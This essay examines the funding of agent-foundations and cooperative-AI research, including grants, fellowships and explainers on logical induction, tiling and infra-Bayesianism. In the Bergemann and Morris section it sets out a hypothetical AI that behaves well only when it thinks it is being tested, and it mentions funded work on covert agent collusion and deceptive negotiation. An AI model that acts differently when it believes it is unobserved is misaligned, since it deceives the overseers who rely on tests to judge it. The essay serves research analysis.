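For example, one policy gives Ann 9 and Bob 2, and another gives Ann 5 and Bob 4. The sums are 11 and 9, so adding favours the first policy. The products are 18 and 20, so multiplying favours the second. If we measure Bob's utility in units a tenth the size, his numbers become 20 and 40. The sums become 29 and 45, so adding now favours the second policy, although nobody's preferences have changed. The products become 180 and 200, so multiplying still favours the second.

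The multi-agent learning grant that probably reached the most people was $134,175 for a contest run by Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Teams trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams, at about $1,150 per team. A contest is a cheap way to draw attention to a problem, but it needs entries that a computer can score, and it is difficult to score a new definition of intention that way.

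The largest grant outside Carnegie Mellon, also $500,000, paid for Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford to study how people judge whether one simulated agent helped or hindered another. Another $450,000 went to Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley to test how language models negotiate, deceive and cooperate in conversation.

The foundation's criteria help explain the small share for theory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's guidance for applicants, *Research Grants 2025*, generally excludes work on aligning one machine with one person. The foundation also thinks the most important failures of cooperation happen when agents have different goals. Both criteria count against assistance games, which usually have one person and one machine with the same goal. The foundation also warns that theory that relies on very restrictive assumptions may reveal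 nothing about real AI systems. Its two top priorities for 2025 were understanding and evaluating the abilities and tendencies that affect how AI systems cooperate.

Those rules are sensible for a charity that wants real machines to cooperate, but they make it hard to tell what other academics wanted to study, because the foundation doesn't publish the proposals it rejects. Few theorists may have applied, or many may have applied and been turned down.

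Its PhD fellowships have moved in a similar direction. FOCAL's Emanuel Tewolde, who studies forgetful programs, was among the 2025 fellows (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). For 2026 the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants. One will study the circuits that let agents coordinate secretly, and another will build a testbed with decoy agents that try to expose collusion (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026).

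The 2027 fellowship no longer pays tuition or living costs. Fellows will instead get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, plus $600 for wellbeing and productivity (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*). This will help a student who already has a stipend and needs to run experiments more than a theorist who needs to give up a teaching job.

### The $10 million call of 2026

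In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org, offered up to $10 million for research on large populations of AI agents with different owners. That maximum is almost three times the total of the foundation's 17 published grants.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists several theoretical problems, including how to decide when a group of machines counts as a single agent with goals of its own. Existing definitions often require too many observations and experiments to be practical. For example, testing every possible group among 30 agents would mean testing more than a billion groups.

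Another problem is how machines can make promises that others will believe when no one can enforce them. The funders suggest delegating to a smaller agent whose code the other side can check, and they cite Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium. They also want new work on mechanism design (choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result) and on what information to reveal to which agents.

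But the call leaves little room for theory on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* rules out purely conceptual or philosophical work, the safety of single agents, and "toy systems". The last category includes simple repeated games, unless the applicant can credibly extend the results to language-model agents that use tools and remember past events. The funders list Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld's 2023 paper among the works they build on. Yet if the two proposed to prove another theorem about copying programs in the prisoner's dilemma, they would have to explain how it applied to a realistic population of agents.

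Paying in stages also favours projects with visible milestones. Schmidt Sciences usually funds a large project one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*). After a year, a team building a testbed can show what it has finished, while a mathematician may have only a list of failed approaches. The biomedical evidence suggests that scientists take more risks when a funder tolerates early failure.

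The funders ask applicants to explain why companies are unlikely to solve the problem they propose to study. This only partly tests whether the work depends on the funders' money, since a professor might do it anyway with a government grant or no grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation had announced no winners by late October 2026.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more welcoming to theorists. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Its organisers "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates" (*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*), including computational complexity, information theory and cryptography, and economic theory. In economics and game theory, they wanted rules and incentives that would steer strategic machines towards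 good outcomes, and they welcomed new abstractions (UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*).

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners had by then raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). That is an average of about £450,000 per project. The winners include LawZero, a charity building an AI system meant to have as little agency as possible, and two Stanford physicists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the results of training easier to predict.

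The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the winning project closest to agent foundations. They plan to apply mechanism design and information design to AI. Information design is the study of how to influence people's choices by deciding what they learn.

For example, it could apply to a machine that a developer gives 100 tasks, of which 30 are tests and 70 are real. The machine behaves well only when it thinks the chance that it is in a test is at least 50%. If it can't tell the tasks apart, it puts the chance at 30% and misbehaves every time. If it can always recognise tests, it behaves well in the 30 tests and misbehaves in all 70 real tasks.

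Now the developer attaches a label to all 30 tests and to 30 of the real tasks. When the machine sees the label, there is a 50% chance that the task is a test, so it behaves well in the 60 labelled tasks, including the 30 real ones. It still misbehaves in the other 40. The developer has improved its behaviour without changing its goals, even though the machine knows exactly how the labels work.

UK AISI reports that the economists will also study "memory design", or what a machine should remember and forget. This is close to the work on forgetful programs at Carnegie Mellon and at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Bergemann and Morris had been studying information and incentives long before the Alignment Project existed, and the grant may have given them a reason to apply their existing methods to AI.

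The £27 million was worth about $35 million. Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A single round supported by governments and companies was therefore almost three times what the area's largest philanthropic funder spent in a year, though many of the projects the round funded were not theoretical.

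The institute originally expected to open a second round in summer 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). One round is enough for an established economist to try a new subject, but it is less reassuring for a student choosing a topic for the next five years.

### A year without teaching

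The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund makes much smaller grants than these, but it has published its reasons for many of them. In October 2019 it gave £66,000 to free Arif Ahmed, a Cambridge philosopher, from teaching for a year so that he could study evidential decision theory and write a book on it. He had already defended the theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

One of Ahmed's arguments assumes that the distant past determines everything people do. A woman must choose between two bets on the claim that the past determined she would take the second bet. If the claim is true, the first bet wins $10 and the second wins $1. If it is false, the first bet loses $1 and the second loses $10.

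Causal decision theory recommends the first bet because she can't affect the past, and the first bet pays $9 more than the second whether the claim is true or false. Evidential decision theory recommends the second. If she takes it, the claim is true and she is certain to win $1, whereas if she takes the first, the claim is false and she is certain to lose $1. A defender of causal decision theory might reply that she has nothing left to decide if she is certain the past has settled her choice.

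The fund's managers wanted more academic philosophers to take such arguments seriously. They thought Ahmed was exceptionally well suited to the work but were unsure whether it would ever be useful for AI safety (Center on Long-Term Risk). They also wanted practice making grants to academics.

Cambridge University Press published Ahmed's short book *Evidential Decision Theory* in 2021. The year off probably helped him finish it sooner, though he might well have written it eventually, given his earlier work. In 2023 he became the first director for freedom of speech at England's university regulator, which left him much less time for decision theory.

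The fund had made a similar grant a year earlier to Daniel Kokotajlo, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina. The $27,450 grant let him double his research hours for a year to study the neglected question of whether AI systems that never communicate could still affect each other's decisions by reasoning about each other. Kokotajlo later left academic philosophy, worked at OpenAI and started the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI.

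### A bet on bargaining

Michael Wellman's $251,060 grant at Michigan, on which the managers disagreed, was for improving a method he already used, called empirical game-theoretic analysis. Researchers start with a handful of strategies and run them against each other many times in a simulator. They put the average payoffs in a table and find an equilibrium. Then they train a new strategy to do as well as possible against that equilibrium, add it to the table and repeat.

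Suppose two agents have to divide $10, and the researchers start with a tough strategy and a soft one. Two tough agents fail to agree and get nothing. A tough agent gets $6 from a soft one, which keeps $4, and two soft agents get $5 each. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same mixture, each is tough 20% of the time and earns $4.80 on average. The researchers might then train an agent that starts tough and gives way just before the deadline. If it earns more than $4.80 against the mixture, they add it to the payoff table and look for a new equilibrium.

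The managers who favoured the grant hoped that Wellman's papers would get multi-agent learning researchers interested in bargaining, and that others would use his tools. In 2022 Wellman, Christine Konicki and Mithun Chakraborty published a version of the method that keeps track of the order of moves and what each player knows. This is useful for bargaining, where an early offer can reveal how much someone is willing to pay. The paper fits the plan, but its date alone doesn't prove that this grant paid for it.

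Wellman and Chakraborty later won $347,424 from the Cooperative AI Foundation to measure how well AI agents cooperate, including agents based on language models. Chakraborty also joined a $150,000 project on negotiating agents that the University of Michigan and OpenAI began supporting in August 2025. An AI company now has its own reasons to pay for research on bargaining, so a similar project would probably be easier to fund today than in 2021.

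### From decision theory to machine learning

Johannes Treutlein is the clearest case of a small grant helping someone move into a new field. He had left a successful career in music for mathematics and machine learning, worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and co-written *The Evidentialist's Wager*. The fund paid for his master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. It added about $24,000 when the pandemic delayed his start and a similar sum when he extended his studies, for a total of about $145,000.

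Treutlein planned to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Center on Long-Term Risk says he based this plan on part of the charity's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). The funder therefore influenced his topic, though some of that influence probably came from his job there, before he applied for a grant.

In 2021 Treutlein, Michael Dennis, Oesterheld and Jakob Foerster published a paper on how machines can cooperate with partners they haven't trained with. In a standard example, two machines each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Machines that train together might settle on the fourth lever and always score 1. Machines that train separately can't tell which of the nine equal levers the other will choose. If each picks one of the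 nine at random, they match about once in nine attempts and average about 0.11 points. They do much better by pulling the tenth lever, which both can identify.

An earlier method handled this example correctly. Treutlein and his colleagues were the first to precisely define the general problem, and they showed that the method could still fail when several plans looked equally good. They also proved that it works if the machines break such ties consistently.

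Treutlein also helped write *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, as did Roger Grosse of Toronto. The paper combined the decision theory Treutlein already knew with the neural networks he had gone to Toronto to study. He might have found another scholarship, since several competitive programmes had admitted him. But the grant covered his living costs as well as tuition, and he produced relevant research much sooner than a new professor could have set up a group.

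### Grants to whole groups

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended money for research groups at many universities. In early 2021, its largest university grant was $1 million for David Krueger's group at Cambridge, which worked mainly on deep learning. It recommended slightly less for his co-author Andrew Critch at Berkeley.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $480,000 for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University. The philosopher Seth Lazar leads the lab, which studies the ethics and political philosophy of AI. For example, its members ask when a company's power over people through algorithms is legitimate. They share some interests with decision theorists, but they mainly study how people should use and govern machines.

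The fund's 2026 recommendation of $460,000 for Cornell's LIL Lab is further from agent foundations. Yoav Artzi's group works on natural language processing, including systems that learn language by interacting with people. The recommended amount is almost four times the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant for research on intention by Halpern, who is also at Cornell.

The nearest match is a small programme at Vanderbilt University called Formal Epistemology and AI Safety. Formal epistemologists use probability and logic to study what a rational agent should believe, including questions such as logical uncertainty and the Sleeping Beauty problem. The fund recommended $5,000 for the programme in 2026, its smallest grant to any university that year. It had also recommended $38,000 for Vanderbilt in 2024 without naming a group. Even if both grants were for formal epistemology, they would pay for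 some travel and a few workshops, but not a full doctorate.

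## Which problems stayed outside universities, and was money the reason?

In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.7 million for three groups that study agent foundations outside universities. Vanderbilt's formal epistemologists got $5,000 in the same round. The independent groups work mainly on problems that few academics have taken up, including logical uncertainty, agents that build their own successors, agents that are part of the world they reason about, and learning in a world too complicated to model.

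Logical uncertainty is the best test of whether money was the obstacle. MIRI published a partial solution, logical induction, in 2016, and an interested professor could have started building on it in their spare time, without funding.

### How logical induction works

Philosophers and statisticians had known about the problem since at least 1950 and had proposed many properties that a good reasoner with limited time should have. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* lists twelve. For example, statements the reasoner considers 30% likely should turn out true about 30% of the time. MIRI designed logical induction around only two of the twelve: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from its prices at limited risk. The other ten follow from those two.

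Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as share prices. A theorem prover slowly settles one statement after another. Until it settles a statement, a trader's possible gains and losses allow for a share in it being worth either a dollar or nothing.

If the price of a statement swings between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader can repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. A market that no efficient trader can exploit must therefore settle on a price.

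The reasoner also can't let the price sink to zero unless the theorem prover can refute the statement. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on forever, without spending more than $1 in total. Each share might still be worth a dollar, because nothing ever rules out that the statement is true.

The algorithm gives each efficient trader a limited budget, combines them into one giant trader, and searches each day for prices at which the giant trader gains almost nothing. A standard theorem in topology guarantees that some set of prices leaves this trader with nothing to gain, whatever the truth turns out to be. The theorem applies because of a rule that a trader's orders can't jump when prices change slightly.

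That search is too slow to use. *Logical Induction* calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, can't select which questions are worth computing, and has no useful guarantee of how soon its prices will become accurate.

In September 2016, MIRI posted the full paper online, with more than 120 pages that were mostly proofs. A short version without the proofs appeared in 2017 at TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge that Joseph Halpern helped to found. Relevant specialists therefore had a chance to see it, and Halpern had written about reasoning with limited resources decades earlier.

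The clearest academic follow-up to logical induction is the theory of bounded inductive rationality from Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon. It came out seven years later, and one of its three authors, Abram Demski, worked at MIRI.

### Three problems with even less uptake

Demski's main interest is tiling, which *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) describes as the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep its safety-relevant properties. Copying those properties is fairly easy, but it is hard for the agent to trust a successor that may be more intelligent than it is, and whose actions it therefore can't predict in detail.

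Suppose a machine will switch on a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. The old version must therefore prove that whatever the new version proves is true.

Löb's theorem causes a problem if the machine and its successor use the same proof system. A system that could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if provable in that system could also prove every statement, including "this dangerous action is safe". The machine could give its successor a weaker proof system, but each successor would have to do the same, and after enough generations the system might be able to prove very little.

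Logical induction avoids part of this difficulty by using probabilities. A logical inductor learns to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, without having to prove this. Demski has since looked for other conditions under which trust is reasonable. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026), his first paper assumed that self-modification is a special kind of action with known effects. His second allows for the chance that any action will disrupt the agent's own thinking, for example if a robot knocks over the server it runs on.

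*Embedded Agency* (2018), also by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who was first author on *Logical Induction*, is about agents that are part of their world. Textbook agents are outside their world and can't be damaged by it, like someone playing a video game. A robot is inside its world, so any complete model of that world has to include the robot.

One puzzle shows how this can go wrong. A program that can read its own code must take either $5 or $10, and it looks for a proof of what each choice would earn. If it found a proof that taking the $5 earns $5 and taking the $10 earns nothing, it would take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" would then be true, because in logic an if-statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if the whole claim had a proof, it would be true, and by Löb's theorem this means it has a proof. The program may find that proof first and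 take the $5.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose world is too complicated to model in full. Most theories of learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world correctly, or nearly so. But a machine can't store a full description of a world that contains it and many other machines like it. Kosoy and Appel let each hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the option that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

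For example, a fisherman knows only that the chance of a storm is between 10% and 60%. Going out is worth 100 in calm weather and −100 in a storm, and staying in to mend nets is worth 10. If he used the midpoint, 35%, going out would be worth 30 on average, so he would go. But an agent that prepares for the worst would use 60%, which makes going out worth −20 on average, so it would stay in.

Economists have used this rule since the 1980s. Kosoy and Appel mainly added a way for an agent to learn and plan over a long time with such hypotheses. All four problems are therefore related to ones that academics study, and it was mostly MIRI's versions that stayed outside universities.

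### What has changed since Critch's overview?

Around 2020, Critch scored agent foundations 8 out of 10 for neglect, 3 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value. He thought its neglect had fallen only slightly, from 9 in 2015, and predicted that it would still be 7 in 2030. For interpretability, he predicted that neglect would fall from 8 in 2015 to 2 in 2030. The scores are one man's opinions, but he was right that academics wouldn't take up agent foundations quickly.

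He rated the area's educational value so highly because he thought it was the best one for questioning assumptions about safety that might be wrong. He also thought that work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, because small risks add up. To be even 55% sure that none of a million operations with AI systems ends in disaster, people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. But he didn't expect every contribution to help, since a better understanding of how agents decide could also help someone manipulate the public.

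The three groups that supplied most of Critch's best examples have since fared differently. Conitzer has moved from Duke to Carnegie Mellon with far more funding, and Halpern, at Cornell, has received a grant for his work on intention. MIRI's team, which Critch credited with about half of the world's progress, has broken up.

MIRI (2024) announced that it would part with its agent-foundations researchers at the end of June that year. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about the work producing significant results in time. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers had also doubted that the work would help if deep learning succeeded soon. MIRI considered keeping the team as a separately funded project under its fiscal sponsorship but decided against it.

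Demski had been out of work for over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The decision about the team, and later job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He asked readers to support him through Patreon. He later found funding for 2025 and 2026, and by January 2026 he was raising money for 2027.

### Who pays the independent researchers?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the main funders of people who work on agent foundations outside universities. It recommended $1,465,000 for two independent researchers and three groups in 2025, and $1,722,000 for three groups in 2026.

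| Recipient | Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | Seminars and research on basic concepts | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | Kosoy's learning theory | $140,000 | None listed |
| Dovetail | Theorems about agents and their models of the world | None listed | $1,019,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | A theory of concepts | $593,000 | $500,000 |
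| John Wentworth and David Lorell | Whether different minds form the same concepts | $488,000 | None listed |

Wentworth starts from the idea that only a small part of the detail in any system affects distant events. A balloon contains an enormous number of air molecules, but their effect on the far side of the room depends on little more than the air's temperature, pressure and volume. His "natural abstraction hypothesis" is that most minds would learn the same summaries of such systems. If so, people might be able to find their own concepts inside a machine. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a similar aim. Roughly, it is about how to organise information so that an agent can answer each question by looking up only a few short entries, which Eisenstat treats as concepts.

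Dovetail's researchers build on *General Agents Contain World Models*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. Suppose an agent has to choose between making a faulty lamp light at most *k* times in 100 presses of its button and making it light more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 70, it must be acting as if each press works about 70% of the time. Enough such choices reveal the agent's whole model of its world. Dovetail fellow Santiago Cifuentes has extended the result to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything.

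In 2025 all the recipients in the table had fairly broad support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $657,000 of the total through its Freedom Track and $529,000 through its Main Track, and the simulated assessor that averages everyone's views accounted for the other $279,000. Soares was one of the six Main Track assessors, a year after losing hope in MIRI's own team. The fund doesn't publish individual assessors' choices, so it is unclear whether he supported these researchers.

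The 2026 total is higher only because of Dovetail. Without Dovetail, it fell by more than half, to $703,000. The three groups also received a smaller share of the round, 2.7% compared with 4.3% for the 2025 recipients. That was still more than all universities received in 2026 across all subjects.

The bigger change was in who paid: Jaan Tallinn provided all of the money in 2025, while Dustin Moskovitz provided about 93% of it ($1,601,000) in 2026, including $1 million for Dovetail. Moskovitz might seem to have changed his mind, since Open Philanthropy, which mostly gave away his money, had doubted the value of MIRI's research.

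Moskovitz more likely changed his method. Under the S-process, assessors direct most of the money, and some had favoured this kind of research before he joined. In the same round, $1,168,000 of his money went to the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on ageing, so the assessors evidently had a lot of freedom. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Moskovitz is also among the first donors to another new fund, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026. But Moskovitz's reasons aren't public, and donors can adjust the final amounts, so the round figure for Dovetail could reflect a personal decision.

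### Would more money have brought these problems into universities?

None of the large university grants was specifically for logical uncertainty or embedded agents, so nobody knows what such a grant would have achieved. But researchers at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford had money they could spend on almost any problem they liked, and they spent little of it on these two. When MIRI's ideas did reach a university, it was usually because someone brought them. For example, Critch brought Löb's theorem to Berkeley, and Demski helped bring inductive reasoning to Carnegie Mellon.

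Theoretical research also costs little. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a $35,000 grant to Wentworth for his work on natural abstractions. Four of the fund's six managers gave the grant the highest possible score. The fund, which pools donations and gives many small grants, awarded $250,000 in the same round for one doctorate in computer science. Adam Gleave, one of the managers, thought that most talented students could get funding for a doctorate elsewhere. If he is right, a student interested in logical uncertainty was more likely to lack a supervisor than funding.

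A shortage of supervisors is hard to fix because of how universities hire. Gleave advised prospective students to give more weight to the quality of a doctoral programme than to studying the topics they thought important. That is sensible for each student, but it sends them to departments where nobody works on agent foundations. He also noted that people often stay with the subject of their doctorate. Hiring committees usually want letters from established experts, and this field has few. Shallow Review, a website that catalogues AI safety research, lists ten papers under agent foundations and four under tiling agents.

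A shortage of experts had hampered Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, but it is a weaker explanation for what happened to logical induction afterwards, because TARK's reviewers accepted the short version of the paper within a year.

Much of the other work never reached academic reviewers. People usually learned infra-Bayesianism from long forum posts. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, which collects posts on the subject, includes a 2022 video series for beginners. Starting in 2018, MIRI also kept much of its research secret. Demski thinks secrecy slowed the work significantly because it deprived researchers of feedback, and outsiders couldn't build on results they hadn't seen.

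Donors now support places to publish and present this research. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for a new publication, *The Alignment Journal*. It also recommended $20,000 and up to $159,000 in matching funds for Iliad, which runs the conference where Demski presented his papers on trust. They make the work easier to find and cite, though a paper in a new specialist journal may not count for much with a philosophy or mathematics department.

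Some researchers may simply prefer to be independent. When MIRI's team left, someone helping its members find a fiscal sponsor argued in the comments on MIRI's announcement that they would be better off setting their own agendas and raising their own money. But Demski was looking for jobs as well as grants and said he might write academic papers, so at least one of them wasn't set on avoiding universities. Gleave was wary of paying people to work alone for long periods, because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation.

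Doubts about deep learning explain MIRI's decision better than they explain what professors did. A logician can find logical uncertainty interesting even if it never makes a neural network safer, and philosophers had studied it for decades without hoping it would. The doubts probably mattered more to students who wanted to work on AI safety. By the early 2020s, these students could run experiments on real language models and find many more people willing to supervise and employ them.

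Perhaps the biggest obstacle is that researchers often can't agree on what the problem is. Games between programs did well at Carnegie Mellon partly because they already had a precise definition in terms every game theorist knows, so a new student could try to prove something about three players instead of two. Nobody can extend work on "agency" this way until someone defines it. Gleave supported a $60,000 grant for Adam Shimi to work on a formal definition of goal-directedness, but doubted that anyone would find one that everybody accepted. Altair writes in *About this wiki* that agent foundations is too interdisciplinary and unsettled for him to present Dovetail's ideas in a simple order. Participants in a Dovetail fellowship were already interested in the subject, but spent most of their three months learning the background.

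AFFINE argues that funders make this worse by rewarding work that looks finished within months. In 2026 it brought thirty people together for a month to think about the foundations of AI alignment, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it. Telling them to avoid anything they could make significant progress on in a month worked better. AFFINE isn't neutral, because it depends on donors who accept its argument, but a doctoral student who needs publications would recognise the pressure it describes.

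Logical induction has an exact definition and a list of open questions. But the obvious next step, a version fast enough to use, may be impossible or require an entirely different idea. AI could make some of the other questions easier. Demski told AFFINE that with Claude 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". AFFINE's organisers expect such systems to improve fastest at problems that people have already stated precisely, which would leave stating problems precisely as the bottleneck.
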